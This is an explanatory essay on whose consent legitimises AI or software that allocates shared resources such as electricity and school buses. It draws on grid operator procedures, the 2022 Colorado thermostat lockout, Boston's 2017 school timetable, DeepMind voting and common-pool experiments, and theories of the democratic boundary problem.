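# Whose consent counts when an AI system governs shared resources for many people

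## What does it mean for an AI system to govern a shared resource?

An AI system governs a shared resource when it decides how much of the resource each of many people gets, or sets the rules for using it, without first obtaining each person's agreement. The resource might be electricity during a shortage, water behind a dam, space on a road network or a city's budget. The people who depend on it usually disagree about who should get what, and most of them can't opt out as they could by deleting an app they disliked. This raises the question of whose permission could make the system's decisions acceptable, and how a large group of people who disagree could give it. Political philosophers have asked much the same about governments for centuries. Economists and computer scientists approach the question through social choice theory, the study of procedures that turn many people's preferences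 into one decision.

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. A sandwich leaves less for others, and its owner can easily keep it. A weather forecast serves a million people as well as one. Economists call a groundwater basin a common-pool resource because every well lowers the water for the neighbours, and it is difficult to stop them from drilling. An electricity grid does not quite fit that category because a utility can easily disconnect a house, but few people would accept leaving a household without power for good. The broader term *shared resource* covers both the basin and the grid. It means something many people draw on, where one person's use leaves less for the rest and excluding people is either hard or unacceptable. A grid is also a harsh case because supply has to match demand at every instant, so in a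 shortage somebody goes without straight away.

### Advice and decision

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. When a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail, or an agency consults a model before deciding where to send money, people still make the decision, and Lazar treats the model as support. Lazar holds that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects or options in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control.

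Lazar writes mostly about search engines, social media and chatbots, but the distinction also applies to a power grid. A program that recommends cutting power to the west side of town at six o'clock is giving advice if an engineer is free to ignore it, but the same program governs if it controls the switches directly. Its operator is the company, agency or official that runs it and can normally change or stop it.

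In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system advises or governs. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work with residents of Montréal, describes how algorithmic scores and images increasingly influence what cities decide, even where an official makes the final choice. An official who always follows the system's recommendation, or has only a few seconds to check it, is in effect no longer making the decision. A reasonable test of whether the system governs is whether its allocation takes effect when nobody acts.

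By that test, grid software already comes close. PJM, which runs the power grid across a large part of the eastern United States, sends generating plants an electronic signal every five minutes stating how many megawatts to produce, and it calls on the cheapest plants first. In Texas, the dispatch program of the main grid operator, ERCOT, starts automatically every five minutes and should find a solution within about 20 seconds, according to the October edition of the operator's procedures (ERCOT, 2025). A faster control loop, described in *ERCOT Regulation Service* by the industry group ESIG, adjusts generators every four seconds as needed. These programs are optimisers and control loops, not the learning systems most people now mean by AI, and human staff watch them around the clock. But as with an AI controller, their instructions go out unless somebody steps in.

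They carry two kinds of power. A generating company can disregard PJM's signal, though it may pay a penalty, but a household whose line has been shut off has no order to disregard. Lazar calls control that works by removing the option *pre-emptive governance*. In a thought experiment about a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, every forbidden act is impossible, so nobody has to obey anything, yet the residents can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose which acts to make impossible. It is hard to see how their question could be confused, and if Lazar is right that they can ask it, then consent matters even where there are no orders to obey.

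### Why individual consent fits badly

Consent is a permission that changes what someone else may rightly do. For example, a neighbour's consent makes taking their bicycle borrowing rather than theft. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) brings together the conditions that make a person's consent valid. The person must communicate it without coercion, while mentally fit and paying attention, and with true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. The recipient must not mislead or dominate them. Medical ethics adds that a patient can withdraw consent. In short, consent should be informed, voluntary and revocable.

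A patient facing surgery can meet those conditions tolerably well, but a household on a rationed grid cannot, mainly because one setting serves everyone. A patient's refusal of an operation determines what happens to that patient, but when a household refuses a rationing plan, the controller must either ignore the refusal or drop the plan for the whole town. Smart meters that switch houses individually do not remove the difficulty, since the hours one house gains have to come from another. Individual consent gives people control over what others do to them, which on a shared resource becomes control over what their neighbours get.

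Leaving is no remedy either. It means moving house, or buying enough batteries and panels to do without the grid, which few people can afford. Singh's criticism of online consent applies here with more force. Websites and software companies disclose their terms and ask for a click, and people click because the terms are complicated and nobody will negotiate them. A utility that added a line about automated rationing to its standard contract would collect close to universal agreement and learn almost nothing from it. (Political theorists have the same trouble with the idea that people consent to a state by living in it.)

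Speed also makes it hard to ask people for consent to each decision. A program that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, and a four-second loop can act 21,600 times a day. Software might help. Singh envisages agents that learn what their users consent to and deal with other people's agents on their behalf, and such agents could plausibly answer every five minutes. But they would still be answering about a single setting that their users cannot leave, and refusing faster would not change that.

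The remaining kind of consent is *collective consent*, a group's permission for an option, derived by a stated rule from what its members accept or reject. A person who rejected an option may therefore be bound by the group's decision to accept it. Collective consent also depends heavily on who belongs to the group. MISO, a grid operator whose region runs from the Canadian border to the Gulf Coast, owns none of the lines or power plants in its market and describes itself as controlling them "with the consent of our 223 members". That consent is real, but it comes from organisations, not from the households that use the electricity.

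### Four things people could accept or refuse

"Do you consent to AI running the grid?" is a bad survey question because it combines at least four questions to which a sensible person could give different answers.

One decision is whether to use the system at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, put this first in their list of points in AI development that call for a collective decision, and they allow that the best answer may involve no technology. They count everyone the system affects as stakeholders, whether or not they use it. Approval need not be permanent, and Mushkani proposes that cities re-commission their AI systems periodically, much as they would a street.

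People could also accept the system but reject its aim. Bachmann and colleagues point out that choosing what to optimise settles trade-offs between goals such as safety, fairness and cost. PJM's aim is a reliable grid at the lowest reasonable cost. Someone might be glad to have a computer dispatch power and still think that a person on a ventilator should matter more than cheaper electricity.

The last two questions are which actions the system may take without asking and who can overrule it. On today's grids, the operator's own staff can overrule it. Whether the affected people could do so jointly, through a *collective override*, is a separate question. The answers depend on one another. Permission to use a system means little if the operator can later change its aim without anyone else's agreement, and a long list of permitted actions is less alarming when many people can shorten it.

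The third of these questions, permission to act unasked, is the one that the speed of a grid makes unavoidable, and ERCOT's emergency procedures show what it involves. The Texas grid runs at 60 cycles per second, and the frequency sags when demand outruns supply. In the December edition of its procedures, ERCOT (2025) sets out what control-room staff do when the frequency stays below 59.91:

- After 10 minutes, they call generators that are producing less than instructed and bring in reserves.
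- After 15, they may declare a second-level emergency, cut exports and switch off large customers who have sold the right to interrupt them.
- After 25, they declare the highest level of emergency and start cutting off ordinary customers.

The person on duty can take that final step "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel".

Only the large customers consented individually, in advance and for money. Nobody calls the ordinary customers at minute 24. If they consented at all, they consented to the procedure, through whatever public process approved it.

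Consenting to a procedure differs from consenting to a particular cut. A person who accepts the rule "after 25 minutes, cut some customers" does not know whether they will be among them. Not knowing can make their judgement fairer, but it can also hide outcomes they would reject. Someone might accept one-hour cuts in general and object strongly when the same neighbourhood gets six of them in a week. People who withdraw their consent can press for a new rule next month, but they cannot stop a cut that is under way. A standing permission also covers situations that nobody foresaw when they gave it. ERCOT lets its staff reorder, skip or add steps as conditions require. An AI controller with the same latitude would be using its own discretion, and whoever drew up the list of permitted actions would have to decide how much of that to allow.

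*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) bases its mathematical account of collective consent on this idea of standing permission. One example is the set of dispatch actions that an autonomous grid may take without human approval. Society chooses a set of permitted options, which can include every option or none, and a person or system later picks from that set. Any permitted option might take effect, so each has to be defensible on its own.

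### A town with ten hours of shortage

In a hypothetical case, a town of 100 households faces a ten-hour power shortage, and an AI controller must choose one of five plans, A to E. The households fall into three groups: 45 on the west side, 37 on the east side, and 18 with powered medical equipment. The table gives the hours of power each household would get under each plan.

| Households | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking, best first | Approves |
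|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 west | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| 37 east | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A, D, E | B, C |
| 18 medical | 7 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | C, A, D, E, B | C, A |
| **Households approving** | 63 | 82 | 55 | 0 | 0 | | |

Each household ranks the plans by the hours it would get and approves its top two. Real people would not all choose this way, and some west-side families would give up an hour for a neighbour's oxygen machine. With these numbers, approving the top two is the same as accepting any plan that gives the household six hours or more, so the approvals are not arbitrary.

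A *ranking* is a person's ordering of the options, and an *approval* is a person's statement that an option is acceptable. A ranking doesn't show whether any option is acceptable, and approvals don't show which acceptable option is better, so Dong and colleagues ask each person for both. The medical households, for example, rank D above E and E above B but approve none of the three.

A *majority* is more than half, which here means at least 51 households. No plan is the first choice of a majority, since A has 45 first places, B has 37 and C has 18. But a majority accepts each of three plans, with 63 households accepting A, 82 accepting B and 55 accepting C. Majority approval therefore rules out D and E but doesn't decide among A, B and C. A stricter threshold leaves fewer plans. At 60 per cent C drops out, and at 80 only B remains. At 90, a level that Dong and colleagues mention as suitable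 for some settings, no plan passes, so the town has not permitted any plan when the shortage starts.

If the town permits A, B and C and lets the controller pick among them, the medical households could get ten hours of power, seven, or only one, depending on the controller's aim. If the controller aims to maximise total hours across all households, it picks B, which yields 674 household-hours against 642 for A and 627 for C. If it must first guarantee six hours to anyone with medical equipment, it cannot pick B.

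The town needs an *aggregation rule* to get from the table to a single plan. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or policy. The town might also give some households a *veto*, the power to exclude an option regardless of what everyone else prefers. *Veto power* is the share of the options that a group of a given size can exclude. If the 18 medical households could veto one plan, they would veto B, the plan that the most households approve.

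## How have people responded when software allocated a shared resource?

Software already rations shared resources in real places. There are good records of who had agreed to what in two American cases, an electricity emergency in Colorado in 2022 and a school timetable in Boston in 2017. The Colorado software controlled thermostats remotely and the Boston software searched for workable timetables, so these cases provide little evidence about how people treat a system that learns. Two sets of experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a learning system in charge, but only of small sums of money.

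### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home and found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Others reported 88 degrees indoors. The notice on customers' screens gave the reason as "because you enrolled in a Community Energy Savings program", according to BGR's *22,000 Smart Thermostats In Colorado Locked Over 'Energy Emergency,' Sparking Outrage*.

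Most of the people whose thermostats Xcel took over had enrolled in AC Rewards, a programme that paid a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. In exchange, Xcel could adjust their thermostats on the hottest summer days. Based on figures in 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, the programme's 22,190 Colorado participants were about 1.5 per cent of the company's customers in the state. Participants could normally cancel an adjustment, except during system emergencies. Xcel used this exception for the first time in the programme's six years when it took over the thermostats, after an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with the heat.

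Xcel Energy's terms for the same programme in Minnesota, which went into a South Dakota regulator's file in 2019, show how such an exception works, though Colorado's wording may have differed. Customers could leave a "voluntary event" at any time but not a "mandatory event", which Xcel could call only when grid reliability officials declared that a supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Customers agreed to the terms by ticking a box on the enrolment page. Xcel could also change the terms for customers who opted out of voluntary events too often, or remove them from the programme.

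On paper, this is better consent than almost anyone gives to a power grid. Each customer agreed individually, in advance and for money, much like the large Texas customers who sell the right to interrupt their supply. But the customers were poorly informed. Talarico did not know that a lockout was possible, and even someone who had read the terms could easily forget a clause that the company had never used. Participants also could not withdraw at the one moment they wanted to. Xcel probably could not have let them, because a reserve is unreliable if thousands of people can cancel it on a hot afternoon. A utility can still warn people clearly beforehand and let them leave easily afterwards. Under the Minnesota terms, most customers could quit without penalty after a year.

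Some people said they had never agreed. Thomas Nunley told Denver7, in a follow-up report, that he had never joined the programme, but his thermostat locked anyway. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repair visit, but nothing was wrong with her air conditioner. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined an older Xcel scheme that switches air conditioners off and on. If that scheme was the cause, Xcel was relying on permission she no longer associated with her house.

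Many customers told the station that they would accept the control if they knew about it in advance. Talarico went further and objected to treating a strained grid as an emergency, which to him meant danger to life or limb, or something like a massive wildfire. Better notice would not settle that disagreement, which is about when the company may act at all.

An Xcel vice president said that more such events were possible and called the request for better notice "a terrific point". The lockout's effect on enrolment is unclear. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) counted more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of that year, but most of those months came before the lockout and the figure does not account for people who quit. By August 2026, an enrolment page for Xcel Energy's programme said customers could "opt out of any event,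 any time". A customer could not tell from the page whether the company had given up the power that caused the anger or the page had left out the exception.

### A school timetable in Boston

Boston's 125 public schools shared a fleet of buses, though nobody had signed an agreement to do so. Each bus served several schools in turn, so schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. An earlier start at one school could free a bus for another, and moving every school to the same convenient hour would have required far more buses. Most secondary pupils started at or before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, while a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00.

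The district brought in a team from MIT that had won its competition to design better bus routes. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), the district's operations chief said there were 1.8 octodecillion (1.8 × 10^57) possible timetables. The School Committee, the district's governing board, approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families saw the list of new times the next evening. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that 84 per cent of schools would change start times. The figures on race in the table come from GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017).

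| Pupils | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary, starting after 8:00 | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary, dismissed after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary, starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary, starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary, starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

Teenagers would gain a great deal from the plan. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, also said it was fairer because, under the old timetable, white children were much less likely than black or Latino children to start before 8:00. But the plan would close that gap by giving every group more early starts, so black elementary school children would also become more likely to start before 8:00. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. At Mendell Elementary, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

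An early finish also costs some families much more than others. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA cost over $700 a month. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, called the move "shameful" because parents of colour more often had low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Chang wanted to equalise start times, whereas the NAACP considered what those times would cost each family. An optimiser can balance either quantity, but somebody has to choose which one.

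The district did ask people what they wanted. Its survey drew more than 10,000 responses, and most people wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. As reported, the results showed which hours families liked, but not whether parents of young children would accept 7:15 so that teenagers could sleep later, which was the trade actually on offer. In the town example's terms, the district had collected first choices for a plan it could not afford and no approvals for the plans it could. One mother, Susan Lombardi-Verticelli, told the School Committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted."

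The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children, but the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, still had its opening moved from 8:30 to 7:15. Roy Karp, whose three-year-old daughter used a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse, needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Another parent wondered whether anyone had considered leaving the school out of the calculation. To help families cope, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to rerun the timetable for a single school.

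Opponents organised quickly. More than 80 people signed up to complain at one hearing, and an online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. City Council President Michelle Wu pledged to vote against the school budget if the plan went ahead. The district first paused the plan and scheduled ten public meetings. On 22 December, 16 days after the vote, it dropped the new times for the coming year. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes Chang as conceding that the new times had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

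"They listened to us this time," one parent said after the district dropped its plan, in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*. High-school families had celebrated online when they were promised later starts, but the reversal left them with the old hours. It also left the racial gap in early starts in place. GBH described the parents at the hearing as mostly white. A petition measures how many people are angry and well organised, and nobody counted how many families would have accepted the plan, so it is impossible to say whether the protesters spoke for a majority.

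In Boston, most complaints were about the new school start times and what Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) described as "underwhelming community outreach", rather than about the software itself. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* records that the district used the team's routing algorithm for two years running and cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent in summer 2017.

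Colorado's customers could not undo the decision even though they had given individual permission, while Boston's parents undid theirs in about two weeks without having given any. The parents could press public officials and had nine months before the timetable took effect. A household in a power emergency has neither advantage, so how quickly a decision takes effect matters a good deal to how people could overrule such a system together.

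### A rule trained to win votes

In Boston, the public gave its opinion after the optimiser had finished. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead built public opinion into the objective by training an AI system to divide money among people in whatever way would win their votes.

In each round of a four-player investment game, every player received coins, kept some and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player, the "head", always received 10 coins at the start of each round. The three "tail" players each received the same smaller amount, or 10 coins in the equal version. The researchers assigned these positions at random.

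If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, because the coin becomes 1.6 and four people share it. Each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off, so people drift towards free riding, which means living off what others put in. The researchers compared three well-known ways of dividing the fund. Suppose the head puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the three tail players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2, and the three rules divide it as follows.

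| Rule | Principle | Head receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the last rule, the head player starts the round with 10 coins and ends with 8.9, even though rewarding effort relative to means sounds fair. A head player who notices this will stop contributing, and the fund will lose its largest source. Each of the three rules can therefore fail to please people, whether through free riding, inequality or the loss of the richest contributor.

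Training an AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the team first built simulated ones. They recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them, predicting each player's next contribution from what everyone had received, put in and got back. The simulated players also voted. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mainly on their payout relative to their starting coins. The simulation used a formula for this:

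p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

Here p(A) is the probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B, and r_A and r_B are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the player's endowment. If A pays a player one endowment more than B over the game, they vote for A about 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained a second network to divide the fund. It took each player's coins and contributions in the current round as input, set everyone's share, and was rewarded for each vote it was expected to win against a rival rule. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among mixtures of the three principles. They gave the network no definition of fairness. After training, they tested the network on new people, used the data to improve the simulation, and repeated the process.

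In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three standard rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule received 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. That last share was 64.5 per cent when everyone started with equal coins and 47.4 per cent, statistically a tie, in the two most unequal versions of the game.

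The winning rule combined ideas from both sides of the usual political argument. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it paid people largely according to the fraction of their coins they put in, which moved money towards those who had started with less. But it returned almost nothing to anyone, rich or poor, who contributed less than about half of their coins.

The team also tested whether experienced people could match the AI. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour as referees to divide the fund by hand, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule in 63.3 per cent of votes. The human referees had been too reluctant to give the head player a small payout or to reward tail players who contributed much of the little they had.

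A second AI, trained with simulated players that only maximised their earnings instead of imitating people, learned to win votes by favouring the three tail players and largely ignoring the head player. This policy failed with real players because neglected head players soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less. The first AI's rule beat it with 57.2 per cent of the votes.

That result is encouraging for minorities, but the head player had protection that most minorities lack, because the other players needed the head's coins. The 18 medical households in the town example contribute nothing that the other 82 would miss during a shortage, so a controller trained to win votes could ignore them without losing the majority's support. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority to the detriment of a minority, but say the problem was milder in their game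 because the disadvantaged always outnumbered the advantaged. They suggest that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups, but they did not test any.

### A planner for a common pool

The investment game gave players fresh coins every round, so they could not exhaust the resource. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a pool that could run out. They also changed the AI's objective from winning votes to maximising the total money players took home.

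The researchers described the pool to players as a field of 200 flowers. In each round a manager offered flowers to four players, who kept some and returned the rest. The returned flowers grew by 40 per cent, up to the field's limit of 200. In one example round, the manager offers each player 50 flowers, two players return nothing, and the others return 14 and 28. Those 42 flowers grow to 58.8, so the field loses more than two-thirds of its stock. To keep the field full, players must return about 71 per cent of what they receive.

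The team tested three simple managers, each with 40 groups playing up to 40 rounds. Equal offers encouraged free riding, and only 5 per cent of those fields survived. When offers were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60 per cent of fields survived, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, and so could not rejoin. In some games only one player was left tending the field. An equal mixture of the two methods kept 30 per cent of fields going, all with four players.

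The AI planner learned on simulated players, as in the earlier study, and then managed 40 groups of real players. It kept 65 per cent of fields alive to the end, and players took home about two and a half times as much as under the proportional manager, with much less inequality. But its fields did not last significantly longer than the proportional manager's, and a little over a third of its games finished with all four players, compared with 30 per cent for the mixture. The gap was wider in longer simulated games, where the field lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI, 105 under the proportional manager and 32 under equal offers, though the results varied enormously from game to game.

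The AI offered everyone similar amounts when flowers were plentiful, but when they were scarce it favoured the players who returned the most and cut off those who returned little. Exclusions usually lasted one to five rounds, after which the AI made the excluded player a generous offer. By contrast, the proportional manager punished a single lapse for the rest of the game.

The researchers then wrote a short rule that imitated this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional offers, with the weight on equal offers set to (R/200)^22, where R is the number of flowers in the field. Because the exponent is large, offers stay mostly proportional until the field is almost full. The weight on equal offers is 1 at 200 flowers, about 0.32 at 190 and 0.10 at 180. In the first comparison with people, players earned about as much under the short rule as under the AI, and the money was spread more evenly.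 Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained AI than under the short rule, again with more inequality.

Players rated the short rule as fairer and easier to understand than the retrained AI, and were more willing to play with it again, even though the AI made more money for them as a group. If that preference is real, people may choose a simpler system they can follow over one that maximises their total earnings, which would matter for a town choosing how to run its grid.

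However, the comparison has two weaknesses. Each group rated only the manager it had just played with, so nobody chose between the two. The researchers also told players how the short rule worked, but told players under the AI only its goal, which was for everyone to make as much money as possible. The paper calls the second message "intentionally less informative". Players may have liked the short rule because it was simple, more equal or better explained. An equally good explanation of the AI might have closed part of the gap, but neural networks are difficult to explain that well, which is a practical argument for short rules.

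Experience also helped new groups who played three games in a row under the retrained AI. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional manager fell. People can apparently learn to work with an allocator that nobody has fully explained to them. Colorado's customers had no such practice, because the programme had never locked anyone out before.

### From a vote in a game to consent

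These experiments show that software can learn what people prefer well enough to beat standard rules and trained human referees, but consenting to a rule involves more than preferring it. In the investment game, players had to pick one of two rules, so a vote for the AI's rule shows that the player ranked it above the alternative, but not that the player approved of either. The best predictor of a vote was which rule the player believed would pay them more. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a game, but it is not a judgement that a rule is acceptable for everyone.

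The study also didn't test whether an outvoted minority accepts a majority's decision. Each rule's chance of governing the final rounds equalled its share of the four votes, which stopped people from voting strategically but left a lone dissenter with a one-in-four chance of playing under the rule they wanted. The session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8, and being a head player or a tail player meant nothing once it ended, whereas a household that depends on powered medical equipment is in the minority in every shortage. The participants had also given ordinary individual consent by choosing to join the study, which households on a rationed grid cannot do.

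The researchers also chose the rules that competed with the AI, including the one it trained against. Koster and colleagues treat this as a safeguard that keeps people in charge, and they say they are not proposing government by AI. But whoever chooses the rival can in effect choose the outcome, even when the people affected cast all the votes. Suppose the town trained a controller to win a vote against plan B, with households voting by their own hours of power. It would learn to propose A, which wins by 63 households to 37. Trained against C, it would propose B, which wins 82 to 18, and trained against A, it would propose C, which wins 55 to 45. Koster and colleagues checked the rules in their simulated tournament for cycles like this and found none.

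## Who should have a say?

Choosing who votes can decide a result as surely as choosing the options. In the town example, each household approves two plans, and any two of the three groups have exactly one approved plan in common. If the town counts only the west and east households, all 82 accept plan B. If it leaves out the east side, all 63 remaining households accept A, and if it leaves out the west side, all 55 accept C. Someone could therefore report unanimous consent to any of the three plans just by choosing whom to ask.

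Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the deciding group the *boundary problem*. The town could vote on it, but somebody would first have to decide who may vote. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. An old-style Unionist would let the voters of the whole United Kingdom settle its status, while an Irish nationalist would regard that electorate as the product of an arbitrary border. Both could be sincere democrats, and a vote would not settle their disagreement.

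The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve the problem, because a method for making group decisions requires the group to be defined first. Arrhenius replies that democracy is also an ideal about how influence should be shared. A vote can't settle who is entitled to take part in it, but people can use the ideal to criticise the electorate they have. That reply seems right, so a town can start with a provisional electorate and correct it later. But the first electorate has little reason to correct itself. The political philosopher Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that Britain's middle classes were in no hurry to share the vote after gaining it in 1832.

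### Standing comes before the arithmetic

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions in designing any AI system that follows society's views: whose views count (*standing*), how the system learns them (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). In the town, standing determines which households appear in the table, measurement fills in their rows, and aggregation turns the rows into a plan. The mathematics of social choice usually starts with the finished table, so even a rule that treats every voter in it equally gives no weight to a household that has no row.

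Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because a system that learns values has to learn them from somebody. If a self-driving car learns from its passengers how fast to travel, they gain from a quicker journey, while everyone else is exposed to more pollution and has no say in the speed. According to a study that Baum cites, energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on how the car is programmed. Letting the car learn from its passengers is a decision about standing, or whose values count, even if its designers think of it as a technical detail.

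The way a system measures preferences can also change the answer. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car to speed if it learns from their driving, but to slow down if it learns from their stated views on how people ought to drive. The town example has the same weakness because it measures preferences only by hours of power.

Baum concludes that designers who follow society's views still have to make ethical choices, and that this weakens the case for following those views. The first point is convincing, but the second has less force for a public grid. Somebody has to decide who counts, but a council or regulator could do that instead of the designers, in public, before anyone switches the controller on.

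Deciding once who has a say may not be enough, since people can also change who makes up the society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of Baum's later work by the research institute GCRI, includes fertility policy and genocide among the possible methods. A utility could use a much milder method, such as removing late payers from the voting register.

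### Where to draw the line

The simplest electorate is the customer list. Customers pay for the service, the company knows who they are, and they can agree individually to special burdens, as the large Texas customers did. But the list is based on who gets billed, so it omits a tenant whose landlord pays for electricity, and a company with 40 accounts might appear 40 times. It also omits anyone outside the contract who is harmed, like the people breathing the air behind Baum's car.

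A town could instead rely on its ordinary electorate, the citizens of the jurisdiction. Goodin thinks the best argument for this is proximity. Dealings between people who live near one another tend to be frequent, varied, serious in their consequences and almost certain to happen, so it makes sense for them to decide on common rules together. Elections and courts also already exist, so the town wouldn't have to build a new institution for every AI system.

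A decision can harm people who live outside the borders of the electorate that makes it. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. If only Americans can vote, the border site will win easily, even if the vote is conducted properly. Electricity raises less dramatic versions of this problem, since no single town or state electorate matches a grid region as large as MISO's. Restricting the vote to citizens can also exclude people inside the border, such as foreign residents who lose power along with everyone else.

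The *all-affected principle* answers the Mexican case directly. The political theorists Fung and Gray define it as the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can't control. The principle also explains why some people should not have a say. Arrhenius observes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is not Icelanders' business, but that the teachers' hair spray is if it destroys the ozone layer.

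Taken literally, however, the principle requires a different electorate for every decision, so a dispatch program would need a new one every five minutes. Arrhenius accepts that nobody could run a government this way and uses the principle as a standard for judging workable procedures. For a grid, it is sensible to consult people about the rule the controller follows and to include everyone the rule could foreseeably harm.

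That leaves a circularity, because whom a decision affects depends on the options. If the controller can only choose among plans A to E, a neighbouring village may seem to have nothing at stake. If it could also send the village spare power, the village has a great deal at stake, even if the controller decides to leave that option out. Goodin argued in a 2007 article that the principle must therefore cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everybody on Earth. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that an unlimited electorate would be justifiable in an ideal world, although there should still be limits on what it may vote on. His practical proposal, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, is that local people keep control of local matters while a higher tier of government with limited powers gives outsiders a vote on whatever affects them.

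A narrower test, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to the people a rule binds. Being under someone's command calls for more justification than being affected by what they do. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival is affected, but few people think the shopkeeper should vote on the rival's prices. The test can be broader than it sounds. Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for acts such as counterfeiting the state's currency, so under this principle those foreigners should have a vote on the counterfeiting law.

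Arrhenius objects that the test leaves out people who are in danger but not under anyone's orders. Swedish law on nuclear plants does not bind the Danes, even though a plant on Sweden's south coast stood just across the water from Copenhagen. AI control adds another difficulty because, on a literal reading, a generating company that receives instructions from the system is subject to it, but a household left without power is not. Lazar's idea of pre-emptive governance suggests a better reading, in which people are subject to a system if it can remove their options, even if it never tells them to do anything.

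Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had governed themselves, often for a long time. In 1990 she proposed eight *design principles* that the lasting ones appeared to share. Under two of these, as worded in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the households with rights to harvest are "clearly defined", and most individuals affected by the rules belong to the group that can modify them. The case for giving power to people who depend on and maintain a resource is partly practical. Farmers who clear a canal every spring know which watering schedule will work, and they will suffer if it fails.

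This answer has more evidence behind it than the others. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies on their support for Ostrom's principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Criticism came mostly from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They found strong evidence for clear boundaries around the users, and 31 cases had both clear boundaries and successful management.

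But success here meant long-term environmental management, so a group of irrigators could count as fully successful while leaving a village downstream with a dry riverbed. The finding supports drawing a clear line more than it supports drawing it around any particular people. Most households also don't maintain a power grid the way farmers maintain a canal. If upkeep earned a vote, a family with a home battery might have a stronger claim than a family that relies on a ventilator at home.

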